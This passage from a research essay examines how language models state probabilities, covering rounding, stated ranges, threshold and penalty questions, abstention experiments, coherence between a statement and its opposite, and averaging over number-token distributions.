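Many people therefore probably borrowed the interviewer's numbers, which would partly explain the disagreement between first and second answers and perhaps the median width of 20 points. Unreliable second answers would also make first answers look too central even if nobody had distorted them. For example, if some of the people who settled on 80% did so almost at random, their first answers would on average be closer to the middle. The evidence for a systematic pull towards the centre is therefore weaker than it looks. Still, many people gave two answers within a minute that differed by more than rounding allows, and a symmetric range around the first would not have contained the second.

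The 78 people who volunteered a range and then had to name a single number were more consistent. Over 90% of them chose a number inside their range.

### Is 50% a way of saying "don't know"?

A person who is sure that a coin is fair and a person who has no idea what will happen may both say 50%. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) cites a suggestion by the psychologists Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin that some people use the number to mean "I really don't know". A 50% answer of this kind is consistent with any probability from 0 to 100%.

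To find out how common such answers are, Gouret used an American survey about the stock market from 1999 to 2001. People first named the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund might be worth after a year. They then gave the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts. If someone says the lowest possible value is $600, they should put the chance of ending up with more than $500 close to 100%. If they say 50%, they evidently don't have a definite expectation. For 70% of respondents, the first of the four amounts was no higher than the lowest value they had named, so such contradictions were easy to detect. Gouret concludes that at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But 50s made up at most 70% of the answers that the method identified as uninformative, and most of the rest were other multiples of ten or five.

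People who answered 50 in the dementia module didn't stand out either. About 48% of those who first said 50 had an imprecise probability, compared with about 49% of those who first gave a number other than 0 or 50, leaving out people who gave a range or said "don't know" at the start. The median range was 20 points wide in both groups. The two studies differ in subject and method. Gouret looked for contradictions, which can also arise when people misunderstand "lowest possible", while the dementia module relied on people's descriptions of their own answers. Neither study supports assuming that 50 always reflects ignorance and that other round numbers always reflect knowledge.

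The counts of models' stated probabilities show little sign that models use 50% to mean "don't know." But those counts come mainly from questions on which models are confident and rarely give a probability as low as 50%. A model might still use 50% to mean "don't know" when it forecasts, or it might use another number, such as 70%.

One way to check would be to ask a model separately for each of three invented candidates' chances of winning an election that one of them must win. A forecaster with coherent probabilities and no information about the candidates would give each about 33%. A model that uses 50 to mean "don't know" would give each 50%, which adds up to 150%. In 2008, the Health and Retirement Study checked more directly by asking people who had said 50 about the stock market whether they thought a rise and a fall about equally likely or were "unsure about the chances". Researchers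 could ask a model the same question, but its reply might not match its belief either.

### Asking models for lower and upper probabilities

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) had models give a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer to a question. The prompt defined the lower probability as the smallest the model considered plausible and the upper as the largest it considered defensible.

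A set of such ranges makes sense only if at least one ordinary set of probabilities fits inside it. When exactly one answer can be right, the lower probabilities must therefore add up to no more than 100%, and the upper ones to no less than 100%. If a model gives Lisbon at least 60% and Milan at least 50%, no probabilities can satisfy both. Yang and colleagues' software checks the lower probabilities and repeats the request until they pass. It skips the upper ones because the score for a whole question doesn't use them:

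uncertainty about the question = 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities)

If the lower probabilities of three answers are 50%, 20% and 10%, they add up to 80% and leave 20% uncommitted. For a single answer, the score is the width of its range. Because the software repeats failed requests, the coherence of the final ranges is weak evidence of how coherent the model's first attempts were.

Yang and colleagues wanted these ranges to capture the model's lack of knowledge, separately from any ambiguity in the question. England and Wales hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup together, so a model asked for "the" host country may be uncertain which of two right answers to give even if it has all the facts. The researchers measured this ambiguity with bets. For each answer, the model had to state the most it would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if that answer was correct, and the prices had to add up to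 one dollar. The more evenly the model spread the dollar across the answers, the more ambiguous the researchers considered the question.

The betting prompt can't reveal an imprecise belief because of its rule about the sum. Someone who puts each of two answers between 40% and 60% would pay at most 40 cents for either ticket, and the software would reject those prices because they add up to 80 cents. The betting prompt did best at picking out questions with several right answers, ahead of a prompt that asked directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous. But some of that success could come from its instruction to consider alternative interpretations and the possibility that several answers were correct.

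### Do the ranges track what a model knows?

To test this under controlled conditions, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a code to work out from examples. The code moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. They changed each letter of the coded examples to lower case with probability p, and accepted answers in any mix of upper and lower case. Raising p adds randomness that the model can't remove, while adding examples helps it learn the code.

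With 80 examples in the prompt, the researchers raised p from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty in the model's ordinary stated confidence (100% minus the confidence) and in its bets rose roughly in a straight line, but the widths of its ranges hardly changed. The researchers then fixed p at 0.25 and varied the number of examples from 0 to 80. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed, while the uncertainty in its ordinary confidence stayed high. In both tests, the widths behaved as a measure of missing knowledge should.

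The ordinary confidence may not have been wrong, though. If each letter has a one-in-four chance of being lower case, a four-letter answer appears entirely in capitals 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the time, and every other mix of upper and lower case is rarer. So even a model that has fully learned the code should report low confidence if it interprets the question as being about one exact string. A single number can't show both how random the letters are and how well the model has learned the code.

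On real questions, the advantage of ranges is smaller. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on 200 questions from each of three sets. One set was multiple-choice (MMLU-Pro), and the other two contained open questions with a single right answer (from MAQA and AmbigQA). The table gives each measure's AUROC, a score for how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

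| Measure of uncertainty | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Stated confidence, after naming four possible answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Width of stated range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
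| Spread of five stated probabilities | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |

For GPT-5, the width of the range was about as informative as the ordinary stated confidence, with differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Gemini, the width did better by 0.04 to 0.05. On the multiple-choice questions, more than half of that gain also appeared when the model just named four possible answers before stating its confidence, so some of the benefit may come from considering alternatives.

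The last row uses ranges that the model never stated. The researchers asked for an ordinary probability five times and took the lowest and highest replies as the ends of a range. Of the four measures, this one worked best for GPT-5 but worst for Gemini on AmbigQA. The spread could reflect an imprecise belief, but it could also come from random token sampling.

The width of a range can get a good AUROC without adding any information to a single number. Suppose a model has a precise belief and adds a wider margin when the probability is lower, so that 95% becomes 90% to 100% and 70% becomes 55% to 85%. Its widths would then rank the answers exactly as its single numbers do, and would get the same AUROC. That could explain the results for GPT-5. To rule it out, researchers would have to compare answers with the same stated probability but different widths, and check whether those with wider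 ranges are wrong more often or less stable.

Yang and colleagues assume that the models' stated uncertainty is approximately rational, which they say they can't fully verify, and that the models interpret the prompts correctly. Their method can't detect ambiguity if the model doesn't produce the alternative answers. They tested it mainly on questions with short answers and leave tasks such as translation and summarization for later work.

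### Does a stated range report anything inside the model?

The ends of a stated range may be as coarse as a single number. In the dementia module, about 97% of the lower ends and 95% of the upper ends were multiples of ten. If a model rounds both ends to a grain g and states a range of width w, then

w − g ≤ width of the belief ≤ w + g

If a model states a range of 60% to 80% and has rounded both ends to the nearest ten, the belief behind it could be as narrow as 65% to 75% or as wide as 55% to 85%. The model may also have copied the range from an example in the prompt, as many survey respondents seem to have copied the interviewer's example. Yang and colleagues' instructions for stating a range avoid this problem because they contain no sample range.

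An imprecise belief should also change more than a precise one when new evidence arrives. Suppose a bent coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 throws. Three more tails reduce the share of heads from 70% to 54%. If it has landed heads 700 times in 1,000 throws, three more tails reduce the share only to 69.8%. A model whose ranges mean something should state a wider range in the first case and then change its stated probability more. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a model could pass by applying what it has learned from statistics textbooks. The experiment with the code has a similar weakness, because the model could narrow its ranges simply because the prompt contains more examples. A useful control would be to give it eighty examples that follow no consistent code. If the ranges became just as narrow, the model would be responding to the number of examples and not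 to what it had learned from them.

A model's choices provide some further evidence. On AmbigQA, Yang and colleagues compared a model's answers with those that several decision rules would pick. The best match was the cautious rule of choosing the answer with the highest lower probability. So the lower ends of the ranges are related to what the model does, but the answer with the highest lower probability will often also have the highest single probability. Refusing both sides of a bet would better distinguish a range from a single number. A model that says "60% to 80%" should decline either to buy or to sell the ticket at 70 cents, even if each offer comes in a new conversation where the range isn't visible.

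The most direct test would use the method of Kumaran and colleagues, who copied internal activity from one question to another and watched the stated confidence change. Researchers could take two questions for which a model states the same probability but gives ranges of different widths, then copy the activity at the line break after the answer from one to the other. If the width changed but the stated probability didn't, the model would have a signal for imprecision that is separate from its confidence. If the width changed only when the probability did, the model would probably be deriving its range from a single level of confidence. The experiment needs a model with open weights, and outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of the OpenAI and Google models that Yang and colleagues used.

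## Can different questions narrow the range?

If a model rounds to the nearest ten and says "about 70%", its belief is between 65% and 75%. Asking for the number again may produce another rounded number, and asking for a range produces two rounded numbers. Asking the model to choose between options avoids this problem because the reply contains no number to round.

### Threshold questions

Suppose a user offers the model an imaginary choice between winning $100 if Lisbon's metro opened before Milan's and entering a lottery with a 65% chance of paying $100. If the model picks the Lisbon bet, its belief that Lisbon's opened first is above 65%, and if it picks the lottery, its belief is below that. Economists call the lottery probability at which someone is indifferent between the two options a matching probability. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, lists this method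 among the standard ways to elicit beliefs.

If the user always sets the lottery at the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves it. A model with a belief of 68% would answer like this:

| Lottery | Model picks | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lisbon | 50 to 100 |
| 75% | Lottery | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5% | Lisbon | 62.5 to 75 |
| 68.75% | Lottery | 62.5 to 68.75 |
| 65.625% | Lisbon | 65.625 to 68.75 |

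Five answers narrow a 100-point range to about 3 points. Someone who already trusts the range from 65 to 75 needs only two answers to narrow it to 2.5 points. The method can also handle phrases. A prompt in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) asks a model to choose between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words. The percentage at which the model switches its choice shows what probability it assigns to the words.

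The method assumes that the model compares the same unrounded belief with every lottery. It might instead produce its usual rounded figure of 70% and compare that. A model with a belief of 66% would then pick Lisbon over a 68% lottery, and the range would narrow around 70% and exclude the belief. Researchers could check for this by running the procedure on several hundred questions. If the results cluster at multiples of five, the procedure has probably recovered only the rounded reports.

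Wrong answers do more damage, and the halving procedure doesn't reveal them. If the model with a belief of 68% picks the 50% lottery by mistake and answers the next four questions correctly, its final range is 46.9% to 50%, and none of its answers contradict each other. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time.

Asking about fixed thresholds, each in a new conversation, reveals such errors. Say a model picks Lisbon over lotteries of 60%, 65% and 75%, but picks the lottery at 70% and 80%. No single belief fits all five answers. If we allow for one wrong answer, the belief lies either between 65% and 70% or between 75% and 80%. If we allow for two, it could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, which is wider than the range we started with.

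Mentioning a number may also change the belief. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became significantly less coherent when the prompt included the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". A remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70% had one of the largest effects. The number in a question about a 65% lottery could also influence the answer.

### Penalties for wrong answers

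A scoring system can set a threshold without mentioning a probability. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If it believes with probability p that its answer is right, its expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 2 the threshold is 66.7%, and with a penalty of 3 it is 75%. So if a model maximizes its expected score, and it answers at c = 2 but abstains at c = 3, its belief is between 66.7% and 75%. To test any other threshold t, the user sets c = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 70% needs a penalty of about 2.33, and if the model abstains at that penalty too, the range shrinks to 66.7% to 70%.

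This works only if the model's choice depends on nothing but its belief and the points. Training might have biased a model towards answering, as if any answer, right or wrong, earned an extra 0.2 points. Its threshold would then be 60% instead of 66.7% at c = 2, and 70% instead of 75% at c = 3. With a belief of 65%, it would answer at c = 2 and abstain at c = 3, and we would wrongly put its belief between 66.7% and 75%.

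Economists have the same difficulty with people. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts a classic example in which a woman thinks her paralyzed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If it were worth three times as much, she would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he recovers, and an observer would take her belief to be 25%. She would also value that ticket the same as a 25% chance of a dollar, so threshold questions would give the same wrong answer. Bets reveal a belief only if the bettor has no other stake in the outcome, or if the observer knows how large that stake is.

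### Does confidence drive abstention?

Kumaran and colleagues tested how models decide whether to answer, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first of four phases, the models had to answer, so the researchers could measure their confidence before letting them abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In the second phase, it could abstain, and it did so on 56.6% of the questions, although every question had a right answer among the options. It got 69.1% of the remaining questions right.

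In the third phase, the researchers altered the model's confidence. They compared Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new ones. It abstained on 7.0% of questions under the strongest adjustment towards high confidence, and on 66.5% under the strongest adjustment towards low confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift of confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter from a change in how the model acted on its confidence. The whole method depends on confidence causing abstention, and this is good evidence that it does, at least in Gemma.

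The fourth phase tested whether models apply a threshold they are given. The prompt told them to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but it switched in the wrong places. According to the fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T ≈ 1.8 · confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched from answering to abstaining at a threshold of about 46% instead of 80%. At a threshold of 70%, it needed about 93% confidence to be as likely to answer as to abstain. The switch was also gradual. The fitted curve implies that with 80% confidence and a threshold of only 10%, GPT-4o would still abstain about a quarter of the time, so a single decision barely narrows the range of possible beliefs. Some of this caution may come from the prompt, which made abstaining sound attractive by describing it as seeking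 advice from an all-knowing model.

Models also differed in how strongly they weighted their confidence. For each point of confidence, GPT-4o's switching point moved by 1.8 points, DeepSeek's by 1.05 and Gemma's by 0.66. A researcher could fit this relationship for a given model and prompt and use it to correct the bounds. But fitting it requires a separate measure of confidence, which the decisions were supposed to provide.

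### Do models respond to the stakes?

Small models barely respond to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a scoring rule under which answering had a better expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right was above a threshold. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. For one model, no fixed belief could explain the decisions on 40% of the questions, because the model abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher one.

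The models' limited knowledge of their own accuracy wasn't the only obstacle. Even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right and asked only whether to give it, they averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties meant they usually should have. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering.

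Smolin and Wilder found better compliance in a newer model. They expressed the same four thresholds (33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%) as an instruction, as a bet and as a pair of error costs, and estimated where each model actually switched. Of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the right thresholds. This is encouraging for the strongest models, but all four thresholds are far below 70%. It is still unknown whether such a model would separate a belief of 69% from one of 74%.

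Adding stakes to a question can also change the belief the question is meant to measure. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking six small Gemma and Qwen models for the probability of an event. A new conversation gave the same evidence, described how serious each kind of error would be, and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models replied without reasoning first, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 points after adjusting for random sampling, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. With step-by-step reasoning, the three most consistent models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of cases.

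Fine-tuning cut the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points and made decisions match the stated probabilities more often. But a perfect match would not help narrow the range, because if a model decides by comparing its stated 70% with the threshold, its choices add no information beyond the 70%. Choices help only when they depend on something more precise than the stated number. The earlier medical study suggests that they sometimes do, because a model's decision improved predictions even when its stated probability was known.

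Other attempts to train models to make better decisions have had limited success. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rewarded Qwen3-14B under a rule equivalent to the one above and found no consistent gain. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with four thresholds. The trained model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, with almost no contradictory decisions. But when Moon also asked for replies of only a few words, the model answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

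### Asking about the opposite

We can also use the fact that the chances of a statement and its opposite add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that Lisbon opened first and, in a new conversation, a 25% chance that it didn't. If the model rounded the 70 to the nearest ten, its belief that Lisbon opened first is between 65% and 75%. If it rounded the 25 to the nearest five, its belief that Lisbon didn't open first is between 22.5% and 27.5%, which puts its belief that Lisbon did between 72.5% and 77.5%. Only beliefs from 72.5% to 75% fit both answers.

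If the model gives 45% to the opposite, the second range runs from 52.5% to 57.5% and doesn't overlap with the first. The two answers can't be roundings of one coherent belief. More generally, if the model rounds its answers r and s to grains g₁ and g₂, a coherent belief can lie behind both only if

|r + s − 100| ≤ (g₁ + g₂) / 2

A trader could still find a compromise between 70% and 45%. The method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) averages the two answers on a logarithmic scale of odds, which here gives about 63%. That may well be a better forecast than either answer, but it isn't a belief that the system reported in both answers.

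The narrow range from 72.5% to 75% is also somewhat doubtful, because it depends on the two answers adding up to 95% instead of 100%. If the model had given 30% for the opposite, which could also come from rounding to tens, the range would have stayed at 65% to 75%. But the answers can also fail to add up to 100% because the model's belief differs between conversations. A model with a belief of 68% in the first and 76% in the second would also give 70% and 25%, and neither belief is in the narrow range. If we allow for a difference of up to 5 points, the first belief could be anywhere from 67.5% to 75%.

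In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran this check on Qwen3.8-27B with 480 pairs of questions about short texts. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied, and the other asked whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total was off by 12.2 points on average. The total was within 10 points of 100% in 88% of pairs, but we can learn little about the model's belief from many of those pairs. The model used only eight different values, and 95% and 5% made up 70% of its answers. Answers of 95% and 5% add up to 100% but do not narrow the range of beliefs the model might hold.

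In the other 12% of pairs, the totals were off by more than the 10 points that rounding both answers to tens could cause. The overall average implies that these pairs were off by at least 28 points on average. In 47 pairs, the model gave both the statement and its opposite a probability above 50%. Newer or larger models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's pairs added up almost perfectly.

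In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the distance of 15 models' stock forecasts from coherence ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. This distance is the largest change that any one probability needs when we replace a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, and it equals the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecasts. An error of 0.2 points matters little to a range 5 or 10 points wide, but an error of 20 points would leave no consistent range under any of the usual rounding increments.

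Some incoherence may come from bad arithmetic. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of stock returns, but assigned 0.8167 to the combined range instead of their sum, 0.7833. The prompt had listed 60 past returns, and the three answers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model probably counted the returns in each range and miscounted.

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it gave all 14 probabilities about a stock in one reply. This doesn't help narrow a range, because a model that has just written 70% for an event can subtract from 100 to get the probability that it won't happen. Asking the questions in separate conversations can add information, but the model's belief may also vary between them.

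### Why scoring rules leave rounding in place

If rounding loses information, a model rewarded for accurate probabilities might be expected to stop doing it. The usual reward is based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. For a model with belief b that states r, the expected score is

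b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no statement can reduce. The second is the penalty for stating something other than the belief. A model that believes 65% and says 70% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to an unavoidable 0.2275. Rounding to tens never shifts a belief by more than these 5 points. If beliefs are spread evenly, the average added penalty is only about 0.0008.

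A loss this small is hard to detect because outcomes are random. Even if every question had the full 5-point error, the average loss would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 1,500 questions. The logarithmic score, another common reward, penalizes rounding just as lightly in the middle of the scale, but its penalty for rounding up to 100% is unlimited if the answer turns out wrong. It could therefore discourage rounding to 100% without discouraging rounding to 70%.

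Training with such a reward doesn't reliably make a model's probability statements more finely graded either. In the experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's statements still clustered at particular values after the training.

Instead of using a reward, Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of the confidence it should state for each answer. Two of the three trained copies then gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers. The Brier score still improved by about 0.3 across the three copies, because the original model had stated near-certainty for almost every answer. The Brier score can therefore improve greatly even when a model's stated confidence practically stops distinguishing one answer from another. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B used 14 different confidence values.

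## Do the other numbers a model might have written reveal a finer belief?

Before a model writes 70%, it also assigns probabilities to 60, 75, 80 and other numbers that it could have written. Suppose its number-token distribution gives 60 a probability of 0.1, 70 a probability of 0.5, and 75 and 80 a probability of 0.2 each. The average is

0.1 · 60 + 0.5 · 70 + 0.2 · 75 + 0.2 · 80 = 72

The reader sees only 70, but the model may have rounded it from a belief of 72. Whether it did depends on why the model gives the other numbers any probability.

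### Reading the distribution or sampling from it

If a service reveals token probabilities, a researcher can read the distribution over tokens at the point where the model writes the number. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, does this for the whole numbers from 0 to 100. It ignores all other tokens and rescales the probabilities of these numbers so that they add up to 1. If q_i is the rescaled probability of the number i, the average number is Σ i · q_i.

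Without access to token probabilities, a researcher can ask for the number many times at temperature 1 and average the replies. In the example, the standard deviation of the reports is 5.6 points, so the average of four replies has a standard error of 2.8 points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 125 replies. At temperature 0, repeating the question doesn't help because the model writes 70 every time.

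How much of the reply the researcher repeats also matters. If the model starts again from the question, it may reason differently or give another answer, so each number may reflect a different belief. The researcher can repeat only the number by putting the model's earlier answer into the prompt and asking for its confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their experiments on Gemma.

### Weighting the digits

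Merdjanovska and colleagues, who had found only eight different confidence values in Qwen3-32B's ratings of film reviews, tested whether token probabilities could fill the gaps between those values. In their paper, published in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they first compared five existing ways to measure confidence on four text classification tasks, using the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). This curve shows how the accuracy of the remaining answers changes as one rejects more and more of the answers with the lowest confidence. The area is large if the rejected answers are mostly wrong.

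| Measure of confidence | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Share of the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Answer-token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

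The two AUARC columns differ only in how they fill the gaps between possible cutoffs. On the film reviews, a user could reject 23.6% of the answers and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, or reject 39.7% and get 98.7%. There was no cutoff in between because many answers had the same stated confidence. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two points, as if the user could reject 30% and get part of the improvement. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at 97.9% until the next real cutoff. Switching from linear to stepwise moved agreement among answers from first place to last, and the average of four stated confidences from fourth to first. Among the four methods compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement also fell from first to last.

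Linear interpolation can give a high score to confidence that carries no information. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives every answer the same confidence and 65% of its answers are right. The user can reject either none of the answers or all of them, and by convention the accuracy after rejecting all of them is 100%. The area under the straight line between these two points is (0.65 + 1) / 2, or 0.825, which is higher than the score of any method in the table. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.65.

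Merdjanovska and colleagues then replaced each written digit with an average over the digits the model could have written:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(first digit = d) + Σ d · P(second digit = d)

This raised the stepwise AUARC from 0.713 for one stated confidence to 0.736, about as well as averaging four stated confidences did, with a quarter of the compute. On the film reviews, the number of different confidence values rose from 8 to 630, and a user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

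Some of the gain may come from breaking ties. Stepwise interpolation penalizes ties, so adding a tiny random number to each stated confidence would probably improve the score too. The AUROC is a better check, because random tie-breaking leaves it unchanged on average. The digit weighting raised the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670.

Research on models as judges of text quality gives better evidence that the distribution contains extra information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of responses from 1 to 9. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average of the score distribution agreed with the preferred response more often than the most probable score did. When the most probable scores for two responses were equal, the average still picked the preferred one 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared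 with 50% for random tie-breaking. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores computed from the distribution usually beat the single written score. But these are ratings of quality, and a model may well use numbers differently when it states a probability.

The digit formula is also only an approximation, because the second digit depends on the first. In the example at the start, the first digit is 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which contributes 71 points. The second digit should add 1 point, for a total of 72. But the service returns the second digit's probabilities only for numbers that begin with the first digit the model wrote. If that digit is 7, the probability of 75 is two sevenths, so the formula adds 1.4 points and gives 72.4. If it is 8, the formula adds nothing and gives 71.

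An error of a point or less is tolerable, but the formula has no term for 100. If a model gives 90 a probability of 0.6 and 100 a probability of 0.4, the average is 94. A program that reads the first digit of 100 as a tens digit would compute 58. If a model often writes 100, anyone using the method has to handle that number separately.

### When the average recovers the belief

Engineers who digitize signals have long known that averaging can undo rounding exactly if they add the right random noise before rounding, a technique called dithering. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) gives a short proof that the average output equals the input when the noise is uniform and as wide as the rounding step.

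Suppose a model has a belief of 72 and rounds to the nearest ten, but first adds a random amount between −5 and +5. The sum lies somewhere between 67 and 77, with every value equally likely. It is below 75 in 8 of those 10 points, so the model writes 70 four times in five. Otherwise it writes 80. The average is

0.8 · 70 + 0.2 · 80 = 72

The same holds for any belief. If the belief is f points above a multiple m of the grain g, the model writes m + g with probability f/g and m otherwise, so the average is m + f. But the noise has to be wide enough. If it ranges only from −2 to +2, a belief of 72 plus noise stays between 70 and 74, and the model writes 70 every time.

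In a language model, the software introduces randomness only when it draws the number, after the network has computed the probabilities. The result therefore applies only if the network has learned to divide its probability between neighboring round numbers in these proportions, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The distribution in the first example can't have come from this process, because noise 10 points wide can produce only two neighboring multiples of 10, and the example includes 60, 70 and 80 as well as 75.

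A habit of writing familiar numbers can bias the average. Suppose a model's belief is 72 and, without this habit, it would write 70 and 80 in the ratio 4 to 1. If habit triples the odds of 80 over 70, the ratio becomes 4 to 3 and the average rises to 74.3. If habit favors 70 by the same factor, the ratio becomes 12 to 1 and the average falls to 70.8. Taking more samples would make the average more precise but would not remove the error.

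We can still calculate the range of beliefs consistent with the replies if we limit the strength of the habit. Suppose a model writes 70 in 80% of replies and 80 in the other 20%. If we assume noise of the right width and a habit that favors neither number by more than a factor of three, the belief lies between 70.8 and 74.3. With no limit on the habit, it could be anywhere between 70 and 80. A factor of three could be far too low for real distributions, where multiples of five hold more than nine tenths of the probability.

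*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tries to measure a model's bias toward certain numbers and remove it from quality scores. It has the model generate random numbers under many differently worded prompts and treats the average distribution as the model's number bias. For stated probabilities, the plain version of this correction could make things worse if the model's bias differs between picking a random number and stating its confidence. A second version, which puts the instructions for the real task before the request for a random number, might come closer to measuring the relevant bias. Raising the temperature doesn't remove the bias either, since *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models still favored certain numbers and avoided others at very high temperatures.

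The average can also be off because the model moves its estimates towards the middle of the scale. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four older models for the probabilities of future events, five times each, and found errors like those people make. They suggest a model from psychology in which a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation of strength β centred on 50%. For an underlying probability θ, the average judgment is

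(N · θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 4 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 80% produces an average judgment of 70%. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't clearly favor this explanation over a rival one based on noise. But if something like it is true, even a perfect reading of the number-token distribution would give only the average report, which in this example is 10 points below the belief.

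### What the spread could mean

The spread from 60 to 80 in the first example has at least three possible explanations. The model may have an imprecise belief, so any probability in that range seems defensible and 72 is only a summary. It may have a precise belief of 72 and report it noisily. Or it may believe exactly 70 and give some probability to writing 75 or 80 because people often write those numbers.

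A wider distribution doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows less. With the noise described above, a belief of 70 always produces a 70, while a belief of 75 produces 70 and 80 equally often. The second distribution is wider only because 75 lies halfway between two multiples of ten. The spread also depends on the probability itself. Zhu and Griffiths found that repeated judgments varied most near 50% and least near 0 and 100%, so a model's answers could vary more around 70 than around 95 even if it knew just as much in both cases.

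Models also differ greatly in how much their repeated answers vary. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with human participants on tests of cognition, reports that GPT-5.2's answers showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. If the same is true of stated probabilities, averaging Claude's reports would often return the number it wrote the first time, which would not show that its belief is precise.

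Experiments could help separate the explanations. On a scale from 0 to 20, a habit of writing 10 and 15 would favour answers equivalent to 50% and 75%, while noise around a belief of 72% should stay centred on 72%. More evidence about the question should narrow an imprecise belief but needn't affect a habit. Researchers could also compare the spread when the model regenerates only the number, with its reasoning fixed, with the spread when it regenerates the whole reply. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead to numbers averaging 66 and half to numbers averaging 78, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. Regenerating the whole reply then gives an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, although no single text leads to a distribution centred on 72. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation went with the particular reasoning text, which suggests that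 this is a real concern.

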